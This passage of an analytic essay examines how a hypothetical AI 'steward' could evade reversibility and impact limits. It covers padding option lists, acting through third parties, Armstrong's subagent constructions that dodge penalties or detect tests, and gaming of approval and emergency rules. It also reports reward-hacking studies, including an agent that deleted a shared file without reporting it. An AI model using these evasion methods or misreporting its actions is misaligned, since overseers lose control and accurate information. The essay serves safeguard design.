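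The natural countermeasure is to require the steward to show, with each new plan, that people could undo everything it has done so far within the time limit. In the example, this would stop the steward at the fifth change. It works for shared resources that people know about, such as the specialists. But 20 changes form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the changes in any of these might interact in a way nobody thought to check.

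### Trivial options that hide an important loss

Suppose people have ten options that matter, and a steward closes one of them, the power to dismiss judges. It also opens 990 new options, such as extra designs for identity cards, so the total rises from 10 to 999. If drafters had measured value by the number of choices, the steward would satisfy an equal-value version of the duty to preserve options.

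Relative reachability doesn't let new options offset lost ones, but it averages the loss over every option on its list, so a longer list still lowers the score. Closing one option out of ten scores 0.1. Adding 990 new options to the list reduces the score for the same loss to 0.001.

The best protection is to fix the list and its weights before the mandate begins and to judge every item separately, but the drafters would then have to know in advance what will matter. Someone writing the list in 1985 would probably not have included the ability to use the internet anonymously. The legislature could add items later, but a steward could hide the few that deserved attention by submitting 990 candidates for review.

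### Acts that other people carry out

Most limits apply to what the steward itself does. Suppose a mandate forbids the steward to release a gene drive. The steward gives a university laboratory the design, arranges funding and answers every technical question, and the laboratory releases the drive. The steward has obeyed the prohibition and used none of its budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler warn that their ledger doesn't bound actual losses if it attributes acts to the wrong workflow. Attributing this release to the laboratory is formally correct, but it leaves out the steward's part.

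One remedy is to charge the steward for its effect on other people's decisions. If the release would cause a residual loss of 80 points, and the steward's help raises its probability from 10 to 60 percent, the charge is $80 \times (0.6 - 0.1) = 40$ points. However, the steward may be the only one able to estimate those probabilities. The charge also gives it a reason to withhold honest advice or to obstruct people who are about to do something permanent.

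A steward could also build another AI system to act for it. Naiff and Goel treat this as the same problem as persuading a human to act for an AI. This route has received more technical attention than any other.

### The subagent problem

A subagent is an agent that another agent builds. Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Levinstein on measuring low impact, gave a simple example of the problem in his 2020 post *Appendix*. A robot in a gridworld earns a reward when a robot stands on a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and a robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on. Robots can reach a second, red button only by teleporting.

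The designers measure the robot's power by its ability to reach the red button, and they penalize the robot whenever that ability changes. The closer the robot is to a glowing square, the sooner it could reach the button. With a large enough penalty, the robot zigzags along the corridor and always stays two moves from the nearest glowing square.

The robot behaves as its designers wanted until it finds parts for a second robot and builds it. The first robot stays two moves from a glowing square, so its measured power never changes. The second robot steps onto the square, gains the power to teleport and goes straight to the blue button.

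Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, works through the mathematics in a second gridworld, where robots can walk to the red button. Let $d(s)$ be the number of moves the agent $A$ needs to reach it from state $s$. Without a subagent, the agent's measured ability is

$$V^A(s) = \gamma^{\,d(s)}$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acts, and only gains in ability count, the penalty is

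$$D = \max\big(0,\; V^A(s_t) - V^A(s'_t)\big)$$

with $s_t$ the actual state and $s'_t$ the baseline state. The agent starts eight moves from the red button. If $\gamma = 0.9$, its ability is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, and it pays a penalty whenever it gets closer than eight moves. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the agent takes a winding route of 28 moves, for a discounted reward of about 0.05.

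A subagent can take the short route in nine moves. If building it takes five turns, the reward arrives after 14 turns and is worth about 0.23. Once the subagent is next to the red button, it could reach it in one move, which would be an ability of 0.9. But the formula measures how soon the button would be pressed if *the agent* tried to get it pressed. The agent is eight moves away, so its score is still 0.43 and the penalty is zero.

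This only works if the agent can't control the subagent. If it could order the subagent onto the red button, its measured ability would rise to 0.9 and it would incur a penalty of 0.47. The measure therefore rewards the agent for building something powerful and then giving up control of it. This is an especially bad incentive for a steward with a fixed term, because an uncontrolled system would keep running after the steward had left.

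The last-step baseline is easier to evade. An agent that does nothing incurs no penalty, whatever its subagent is doing, so it only has to avoid a penalty while building the subagent. In Armstrong's example, the agent programs the subagent to stay idle for two turns and then act without restriction. Designers might respond by simulating what would happen if the agent followed some test policy for a while. The agent can then program the subagent to preserve the agent's measured ability as long as the agent follows that policy, and otherwise to do anything. Some Volkswagen diesel cars passed emissions tests similarly, by detecting the test. The subagent is still partly constrained if the test policy is to do nothing, because the real agent is also doing nothing and the subagent can't tell the two cases apart.

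Armstrong's results depend on what the penalty counts and on the baseline:

| What the penalty counts | Inaction at the last step | Inaction throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | evaded | mostly evaded |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities | evaded | holds |
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | evaded | holds |

Relative reachability counts only losses, so building a subagent doesn't defeat it directly when the baseline is inaction throughout. Attainable utility also counts gains, and a subagent mostly defeats that part of the measure. Naiff and Goel add that power gained through a subagent can still undermine relative reachability, since a very powerful agent can change the world drastically and keep all its own options open.

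An agent doesn't need a subagent to evade these penalties. Armstrong's general point is that they depend on what the agent *could* do in future, so it can avoid them by restricting its own future actions. A steward could build an army and then bind itself never to command it. Its measured power would hardly change, even though the army would still exist.

### Replies to Armstrong

Turner, who had developed attainable utility, commented on the teleporter example and called the problem the main open challenge in measuring impact. He proposed penalizing an agent for becoming better able to achieve its *own* goal, rather than a separate goal such as reaching the red button. A subagent that kept this measure constant would also have to stop the agent from getting better at achieving that goal, so the trick would seem self-defeating.

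Armstrong found a way around this too. Suppose the subagent takes $N$ turns to build. If the agent finishes on time, the subagent holds it back for one turn and then pursues the agent's goal. If the agent pauses and finishes a turn late, the subagent starts at once. The agent expects the same result whether it builds or pauses, so building incurs no penalty. Once the subagent exists, the agent can do nothing forever and still incur no penalty.

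Turner largely agreed with the diagnosis. The problem had remained after his other improvements, and he took this as evidence that it was harder than the rest, though he doubted it would prove fatal. Other researchers objected that the new measure was a poor proxy for power and couldn't prevent ordinary side effects such as broken vases. Turner has since added a note rejecting the work's assumption that a reward function specifies what a trained AI system wants.

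Another possible repair is to count everybody's ability to achieve the goal, not just the agent's. The agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too capable.

Nobody seems to have solved the problem in general. Nayebi's version of attainable utility scores the state of the world instead of the agent's own abilities, so handing work to a subagent doesn't automatically hide the effects. But the designer has to list every quantity a subagent might disturb.

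Measuring what people can do, as Heitzig and Potham propose, is probably better for a steward. If an AI system takes control of a harbor, the fishing community loses the harbor whether the steward runs that system, built it or recommended it. But the measure doesn't identify who is responsible, so a steward might again have a reason to interfere with people's own decisions.

### Whether gaming requires a hostile steward

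The agent in Armstrong's gridworld builds a subagent because doing so maximizes its reward minus a penalty, not because it wants to deceive anyone. A subagent might also appear without any plan to evade a rule. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, warns that an agent may create intelligent subsystems while reasoning, and must then keep them weak, contained or fully aligned with its goals.

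All six routes could arise from sincere help:

| Route | How a helpful steward might get there | What would suggest intent |
|---|---|---|
| Undo needs the steward | Its own systems are the cheapest way to restore things | It resists rehearsals without its help |
| Options cost too much | People stop using alternatives to a better service | It closes alternatives that people still use |
| Nobody wants a reversal | People like what it provides | It chooses whom to ask |
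| Small steps add up | Each change is worth making | It sizes its acts to fit just under a limit |
| Others carry out the act | People follow its honest advice | It seeks out actors whom no limit covers |
| Trivial options hide a loss | Trivial options are easy to create | They appear just as important ones close |

A subagent that behaves differently during a test would be the clearest sign of intent, but even that behavior could come from training a system to score well.

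Experiments on current models support the idea that ordinary training can produce gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. The training data included mathematics and coding problems. Gaming rose by 32 to 170 percent, and the increase also appeared in settings unrelated to code. Telling models not to use a particular exploit reduced gaming in nearly all of them but did not eliminate it. The researchers expect such instructions to help less in real use, where nobody knows every exploit in advance.

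Models may not regard an exploit as cheating. Thaman found that 72 percent of gaming episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI. To Thaman, this suggests that models often treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving, but written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why a model acted.

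Rates of cheating vary widely between models. In June, the evaluation organization METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. In December, the safety company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios that it ran five times each. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8 percent of them, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8 percent. The two organizations used different tests, so their results don't show exactly how much OpenAI's models improved. In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

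Even a low rate of gaming could matter for a steward with a great deal of authority. If it gamed 0.8 percent of 10,000 important actions, that would be 80 actions. A test can also count only the exploits its designers know how to recognize, and a steward might find ones its overseers had never imagined.

Overseers who discover a loophole also have to decide whether to tell the steward. A sincere steward could help them close it and look for similar ones, but a hostile steward would learn which of its loopholes they had noticed.

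## When waiting also does permanent damage

Overseers who suspect that a steward will find loopholes may make it wait until people know more before it does anything permanent. Waiting can be right even when an act looks worthwhile, and economists have a good explanation for this. But waiting can also do permanent damage, which a reversibility budget misses because it counts only the effects of what the steward does.

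### What people gain by waiting to learn

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined officials deciding whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging. If the officials preserve the forest and later learn that the timber is worth more, they can still log it. If they log it and later learn that people wanted the forest, they can't bring it back. As Sunstein recounts, Arrow and Fisher concluded that officials should lower their estimate of logging's expected benefits to account for the options it destroys. Claude Henry made a related argument about irreversible decisions, also in 1974.

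The adjustment depends on what economists call quasi-option value. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines it as the value of postponing a decision when people will learn something in the meantime, minus the value of postponing it when they won't.

Suppose a steward could take a permanent action that gains 10 points at once and then, one period later, either gains another 60 or loses 40, with equal chance. If it waits one period, people give up the 10 points but find out which result the action would have.

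- **Acting now** is worth $10 + \tfrac12(60) + \tfrac12(-40) = 20$.
- **Waiting without the information** is worth $\tfrac12(60) + \tfrac12(-40) = 10$. People still don't know the result, but they go ahead because the average is positive.
- **Waiting with the information** is worth $\tfrac12(60) + \tfrac12(0) = 30$. People go ahead only if the result will be good.

The quasi-option value is $30 - 10 = 20$, and waiting wins by 30 to 20.

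If the immediate gain is 25 instead of 10, acting now is worth 35, which is more than waiting is worth. The quasi-option value is still 20, because it measures how much the information adds to the value of waiting, not whether waiting is the better choice. A steward required to wait whenever the quasi-option value was positive would therefore wait too often.

Traeger gives the correct rule, which is to act now only if doing so is worth more than the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to act later without learning anything. In this example, that sum is $20 + 10 = 30$, the value of waiting. With an immediate gain of 15, acting now is worth 25, so waiting is better. Comparing 25 with the quasi-option value of 20 alone would also be a mistake, because it would favor acting now.

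The case for waiting assumes that people really will learn the answer, and that they will still be able to act once they have it. If they learn the answer with probability $p$ and can still act with probability $q$, and the two are independent, waiting is worth

$$q\,(10 + 20p)$$

With both probabilities at 75 percent, this is 18.75, so acting now is better even with the original gain of 10. If the opportunity to act is certain to survive, waiting is better only if people are more than 50 percent likely to learn the answer. If they are certain to learn it, waiting is better only if the opportunity is more than two-thirds likely to survive.

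The example also assumes that nobody can repair the bad result. If people could cancel the loss of 40 by giving up 10, acting now would be worth $10 + \tfrac12(60) - \tfrac12(10) = 35$. A dependable rollback plan is therefore a reason to let a steward act sooner.

Fisher later listed three conditions for an option value: the costs and benefits are uncertain, people may be able to reduce that uncertainty over time, and at least one alternative is irreversible. The extra value then belongs to whichever alternative is reversible, but sometimes none of them is.

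### When refusing is also irreversible

*The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) considers a strong form of precaution under which governments must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Sunstein objects that this forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. For example, long testing of new medicines protects people from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from people who need them.

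A stricter limit on arsenic in American drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved more than 100 lives annually, or as few as six. But regulation can make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. On one estimate, spending $200 million on regulation could cause as many as 30 deaths. Sunstein stresses that researchers dispute this effect. Still, someone who wanted to avoid every plausible risk of death could neither adopt the limit nor reject it.

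Sunstein thinks people overlook the harm done by waiting partly because a loss from something new feels worse than a benefit they never received. Legislators overseeing a steward would probably have the same bias. They could also expect more blame for approving one action that led to disaster than for failing to prevent many deaths.

Defenders of precaution can reply that officials neglect distant and uncertain risks, so a rule that gives those risks more weight corrects a bias. Sunstein accepts that this sometimes works, but points out that officials may also neglect the people who would benefit from a new technology. Limits on a steward are milder than the principle Sunstein attacks, since they leave the steward free to do anything people can undo. They share that principle's flaw only when no reversible measure is enough.

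*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2001) puts both kinds of permanent loss into one calculation. In its example, a government can spend an unrecoverable $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, the government will learn whether the annual damage per ton will be $10 or $30 from then on. Adopting the policy now has a net benefit of $0.5 billion under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But the government could wait ten years and adopt it only if the damage proves high.

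The answer depends on how fast the pollutant breaks down and how much the damage might vary:

| Share breaking down each year | Later damage per ton | Expected spending saved by waiting | Expected extra damage from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $10 or $30 | $1.33 billion | $1.24 billion | Wait |
| 1 percent | $10 or $30 | $1.33 billion | $1.49 billion | Act now |
| 1 percent | $0 or $40 | $1.33 billion | $0.99 billion | Wait |

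When the pollutant lasts longer, waiting does more damage and the government should act at once. More uncertainty about the damage then makes waiting the better choice again. If the damage turns out to be high, the government adopts the policy in year ten anyway, so the decision depends on how much it would regret the spending if the damage turned out to be low. If the damage were $0 a ton, the $2 billion would bring no benefit after year ten.

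Knowing that pollution is long-lasting, or that the money spent is unrecoverable, isn't enough to decide when to act. Pindyck (2006) adds in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* that both the costs and the benefits of acting early grow with the amount of uncertainty and the speed at which people resolve it. Sims and Finnoff (2016) report in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that unrecoverable costs often have a larger effect than irreversible environmental damage. That favors waiting more often than environmentalists might expect, but the finding is about environmental policy, and nobody has shown that it applies to a steward's acts.

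Delaying action to study a possible loss can also guarantee that loss. *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) examines the spread of Asian carp up the Mississippi River toward the Great Lakes, where the fish would probably be impossible to eradicate once established. The paper compares the environmental threshold, past which the damage is permanent, with an economic threshold, at which a response is worth its unrecoverable cost. If the environmental threshold is lower, permanent damage is inevitable because it occurs before a response looks worthwhile. An approval rule could have the same effect if a legislature demands conclusive evidence that appears only after the point of no return, since the steward would never get permission in time.

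Acting early can itself keep options open. Sunstein cites Judge Richard Posner's argument that modest cuts in greenhouse gas emissions create an option to slow global warming later at a lower cost. Sunstein thinks waiting to learn more makes sense only if people lose very little in the meantime.

### Malaria deaths during a delay

Yearly estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) give a sense of how many people might die while a gene drive is delayed. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) reports that malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, or nearly 1,700 a day. About 95 percent of the deaths were in WHO's African Region, and most were of children under five. At that rate, 6.1 million people would die over a ten-year term if a steward did nothing about malaria, and the steward would have used none of its reversibility budget.

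*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes precaution as paying a premium to preserve the status quo while new information comes in. But malaria keeps killing people while scientists study a gene drive.

Suppose a drive would prevent half of these deaths, and two more years of study would reveal any serious flaw. If the drive is sound, the delay costs 610,000 lives. If there is a 5 percent chance that it is flawed, waiting saves more than it costs only if releasing a flawed drive would do net harm equal to at least

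$$\frac{0.95 \times 610{,}000}{0.05} \approx 11.6 \text{ million deaths}$$

With a 30 percent chance of a flaw, the figure falls to about 1.4 million. Everything here except the death toll is invented, and the calculation leaves out ecological losses that people may not want to convert into deaths. But it shows how much the case for waiting depends on the probability of finding a flaw.

The steward would also have other ways to fight malaria. WHO estimates that wider use of new tools, including better bed nets and vaccines, helped prevent a million deaths in 2024. Malaria funding that year was $3.9 billion, less than half of the $9.3 billion target for 2025. A steward without permission to release a drive could fund nets and vaccines without making a permanent commitment. The harm from delaying the drive is therefore only the deaths that these measures would fail to prevent. But mosquitoes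 in 48 countries now resist a common class of insecticide, and at least eight African countries have confirmed or suspected drug resistance, so the alternatives may become less effective during the wait.

Researchers are already trying to learn from steps that are easier to contain. In a Tanzanian laboratory, scientists gave local mosquitoes molecules from frogs and honeybees that stop the main malaria parasite from developing, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial-led project brings gene-drive mosquitoes closer to reality in Africa*. Imperial College London's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m* says field trials of this modification alone could start in early 2027. The team will add the gene drive only if the modification proves safe and effective. Nation.Africa's *'Gene drive mosquitoes' set for 2029 release to fight malaria* reports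 that Tanzanian scientists plan Africa's first gene-drive trial by 2029.

This kind of staged testing is probably the best model for a steward, but people can block it too. Burkina Faso's government suspended field studies by Target Malaria, a research consortium, even though the modified mosquitoes carried no gene drive. Countries are entitled to refuse such trials. But someone who opposes a release because too little is known, and also opposes the trials that would provide the knowledge, has removed the main reason for waiting. In the earlier example, waiting without learning was worth only 10 points.

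The health policy site Think Global Health complains that some campaigners describe the risks of gene drives vividly but not the risks of doing nothing. A mandate could correct for this by requiring an independent agency to publish, next to every request for a permanent act, an estimate of the harm each month of delay would cause. It would be unwise to count that harm against the steward's budget, because if every death it failed to prevent counted, the steward would have a reason to intervene everywhere.

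### Exceptions and who grants them

If strict limits can cause deaths, a mandate needs some way to relax them. Most exceptions rely on somebody judging whether a case is urgent, and the steward will often supply the evidence.

The drafters might set aside an emergency allowance, say 20 points of a 100-point budget, and let a small committee of legislators, available day and night, release it. The release would lapse after 30 days unless the full legislature confirmed it. The steward could ask for a release but could not declare the emergency.

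The committee would need to know how often the steward's alarms are right. Suppose a real emergency exists in 2 percent of months, and the steward's systems raise the alarm in 95 percent of those months and, by mistake, in 5 percent of the others. When an alarm sounds, the probability of a real emergency is only about 28 percent, because months without an emergency are much more common. If a second system of the same accuracy also raises the alarm, the probability rises to about 88 percent, provided the two systems make their mistakes independently. A second system that reads the steward's own sensors adds much less. These figures also assume that false alarms are honest mistakes, but a hostile steward could raise an alarm whenever it wanted the extra points.

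When nobody can confirm an alarm, the committee should probably allow only measures that people can undo, such as a quarantine or a temporary shutdown of laboratories. Some real emergencies will then get too weak a response, which is a serious drawback. But without this limit, the steward could obtain permanent powers by describing dangers that only it can see.

Requiring human approval for each irreversible act gives people more control, at least in theory. A legislature or a specialist panel decides every case, and any request they don't answer is refused. But the panel's time is limited. If each case needs ten working days, one panel can decide about 25 a year. If the steward files 500 requests in a year, the panel has half a day for each and will rely on the steward's summaries.

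The steward would also choose when to ask. A request that arrives the day before a predicted disaster leaves the panel with little choice, even if every fact in it is true. The steward should therefore have to give notice as soon as it expects it might need permission, and a late notice should trigger an inquiry. The panel could pay a rival team to argue for refusal. It could also require the steward to make predictions that come due before the decision, so that the panel can check some of them. An emergency claim that arrives too late for any of this should go to the emergency committee, which would still be limited to measures people can undo.

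A mandate could instead set a delay in proportion to the time needed to undo an act, such as one month for every year. The drafters would choose the formula, and an independent agency would estimate how long the undoing would take. Extinction can't be undone, so the formula needs a maximum delay unless the drafters want to ban acts that cause it.

The basic weakness of this rule is that people may learn nothing during the delay, and learning is what makes a delay valuable. If nobody studies the gene drive during a ten-month wait, and the drive would have prevented half of all malaria deaths, about 254,000 people die for no benefit. A better rule would end the delay when the results of specified studies are in, and would set a deadline for those studies. If the steward claims that an emergency makes the wait too dangerous, the agency should decide whether to shorten it, and the delay should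 continue until the agency decides. The steward then gains little from claiming a false emergency unless it can persuade people outside its control. A delay that runs past the end of the steward's term also leaves the decision to its successors, which helps protect against a last-minute rush.

Under the last design, the legislature would decide at each renewal whether the steward's record had earned it more authority. People usually come to trust each other this way, and it would reduce the drawbacks of strict limits over time. But a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. After 1,000 permanent acts without a disaster, the true disaster rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent per act (at 95 percent confidence). At that rate, the next 1,000 acts would have about a 95 percent chance of causing at least one.

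The record may also look better than it should, because damage from a gene drive could take decades to appear and a steward that wanted more power would have good reason to behave well until it got it. If the steward reports an emergency, receives permission to act and then reports success, its record improves even if the emergency never existed. The legislature should count only emergencies that somebody else confirmed. It should also extend authority only over the kinds of act the record covers, since ten years of careful railway building is little evidence that the steward can be trusted with a gene drive.

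None of these designs works well alone. A sensible combination might use delays tied to studies for most permanent acts, full approval for the few largest, and an emergency allowance that permits permanent acts only after independent confirmation. A steward with a good record could then gain more freedom, starting with reversible acts.

### What each side would have to show

Supporters of strict limits would have to show that people are likely to learn something during a delay that could change their decision, and that they will still be able to act on it. They would also have to name the harm they hope to avoid and argue that it outweighs the losses from waiting. For the gene drive, they can point to the planned trials in Tanzania as a source of information, but they would then need to explain what kind of failure, and at what probability, would justify each further year of deaths.

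Critics would have to show that reversible measures can't achieve most of the benefit. For malaria, they would need to estimate how many deaths would remain if nets, drugs and vaccines were fully funded, rather than just quote the current total. They would also have to show that an exception for one urgent case won't become the steward's usual way of getting permission.

The critics' evidence of urgency should also come from a source other than the steward. Malaria meets this test because health workers and statisticians were measuring its toll long before anyone proposed a steward. If only the steward has detected a new pathogen, supporters of strict limits have the better argument for refusing permanent measures until someone else detects it, even though the steward may be telling the truth.
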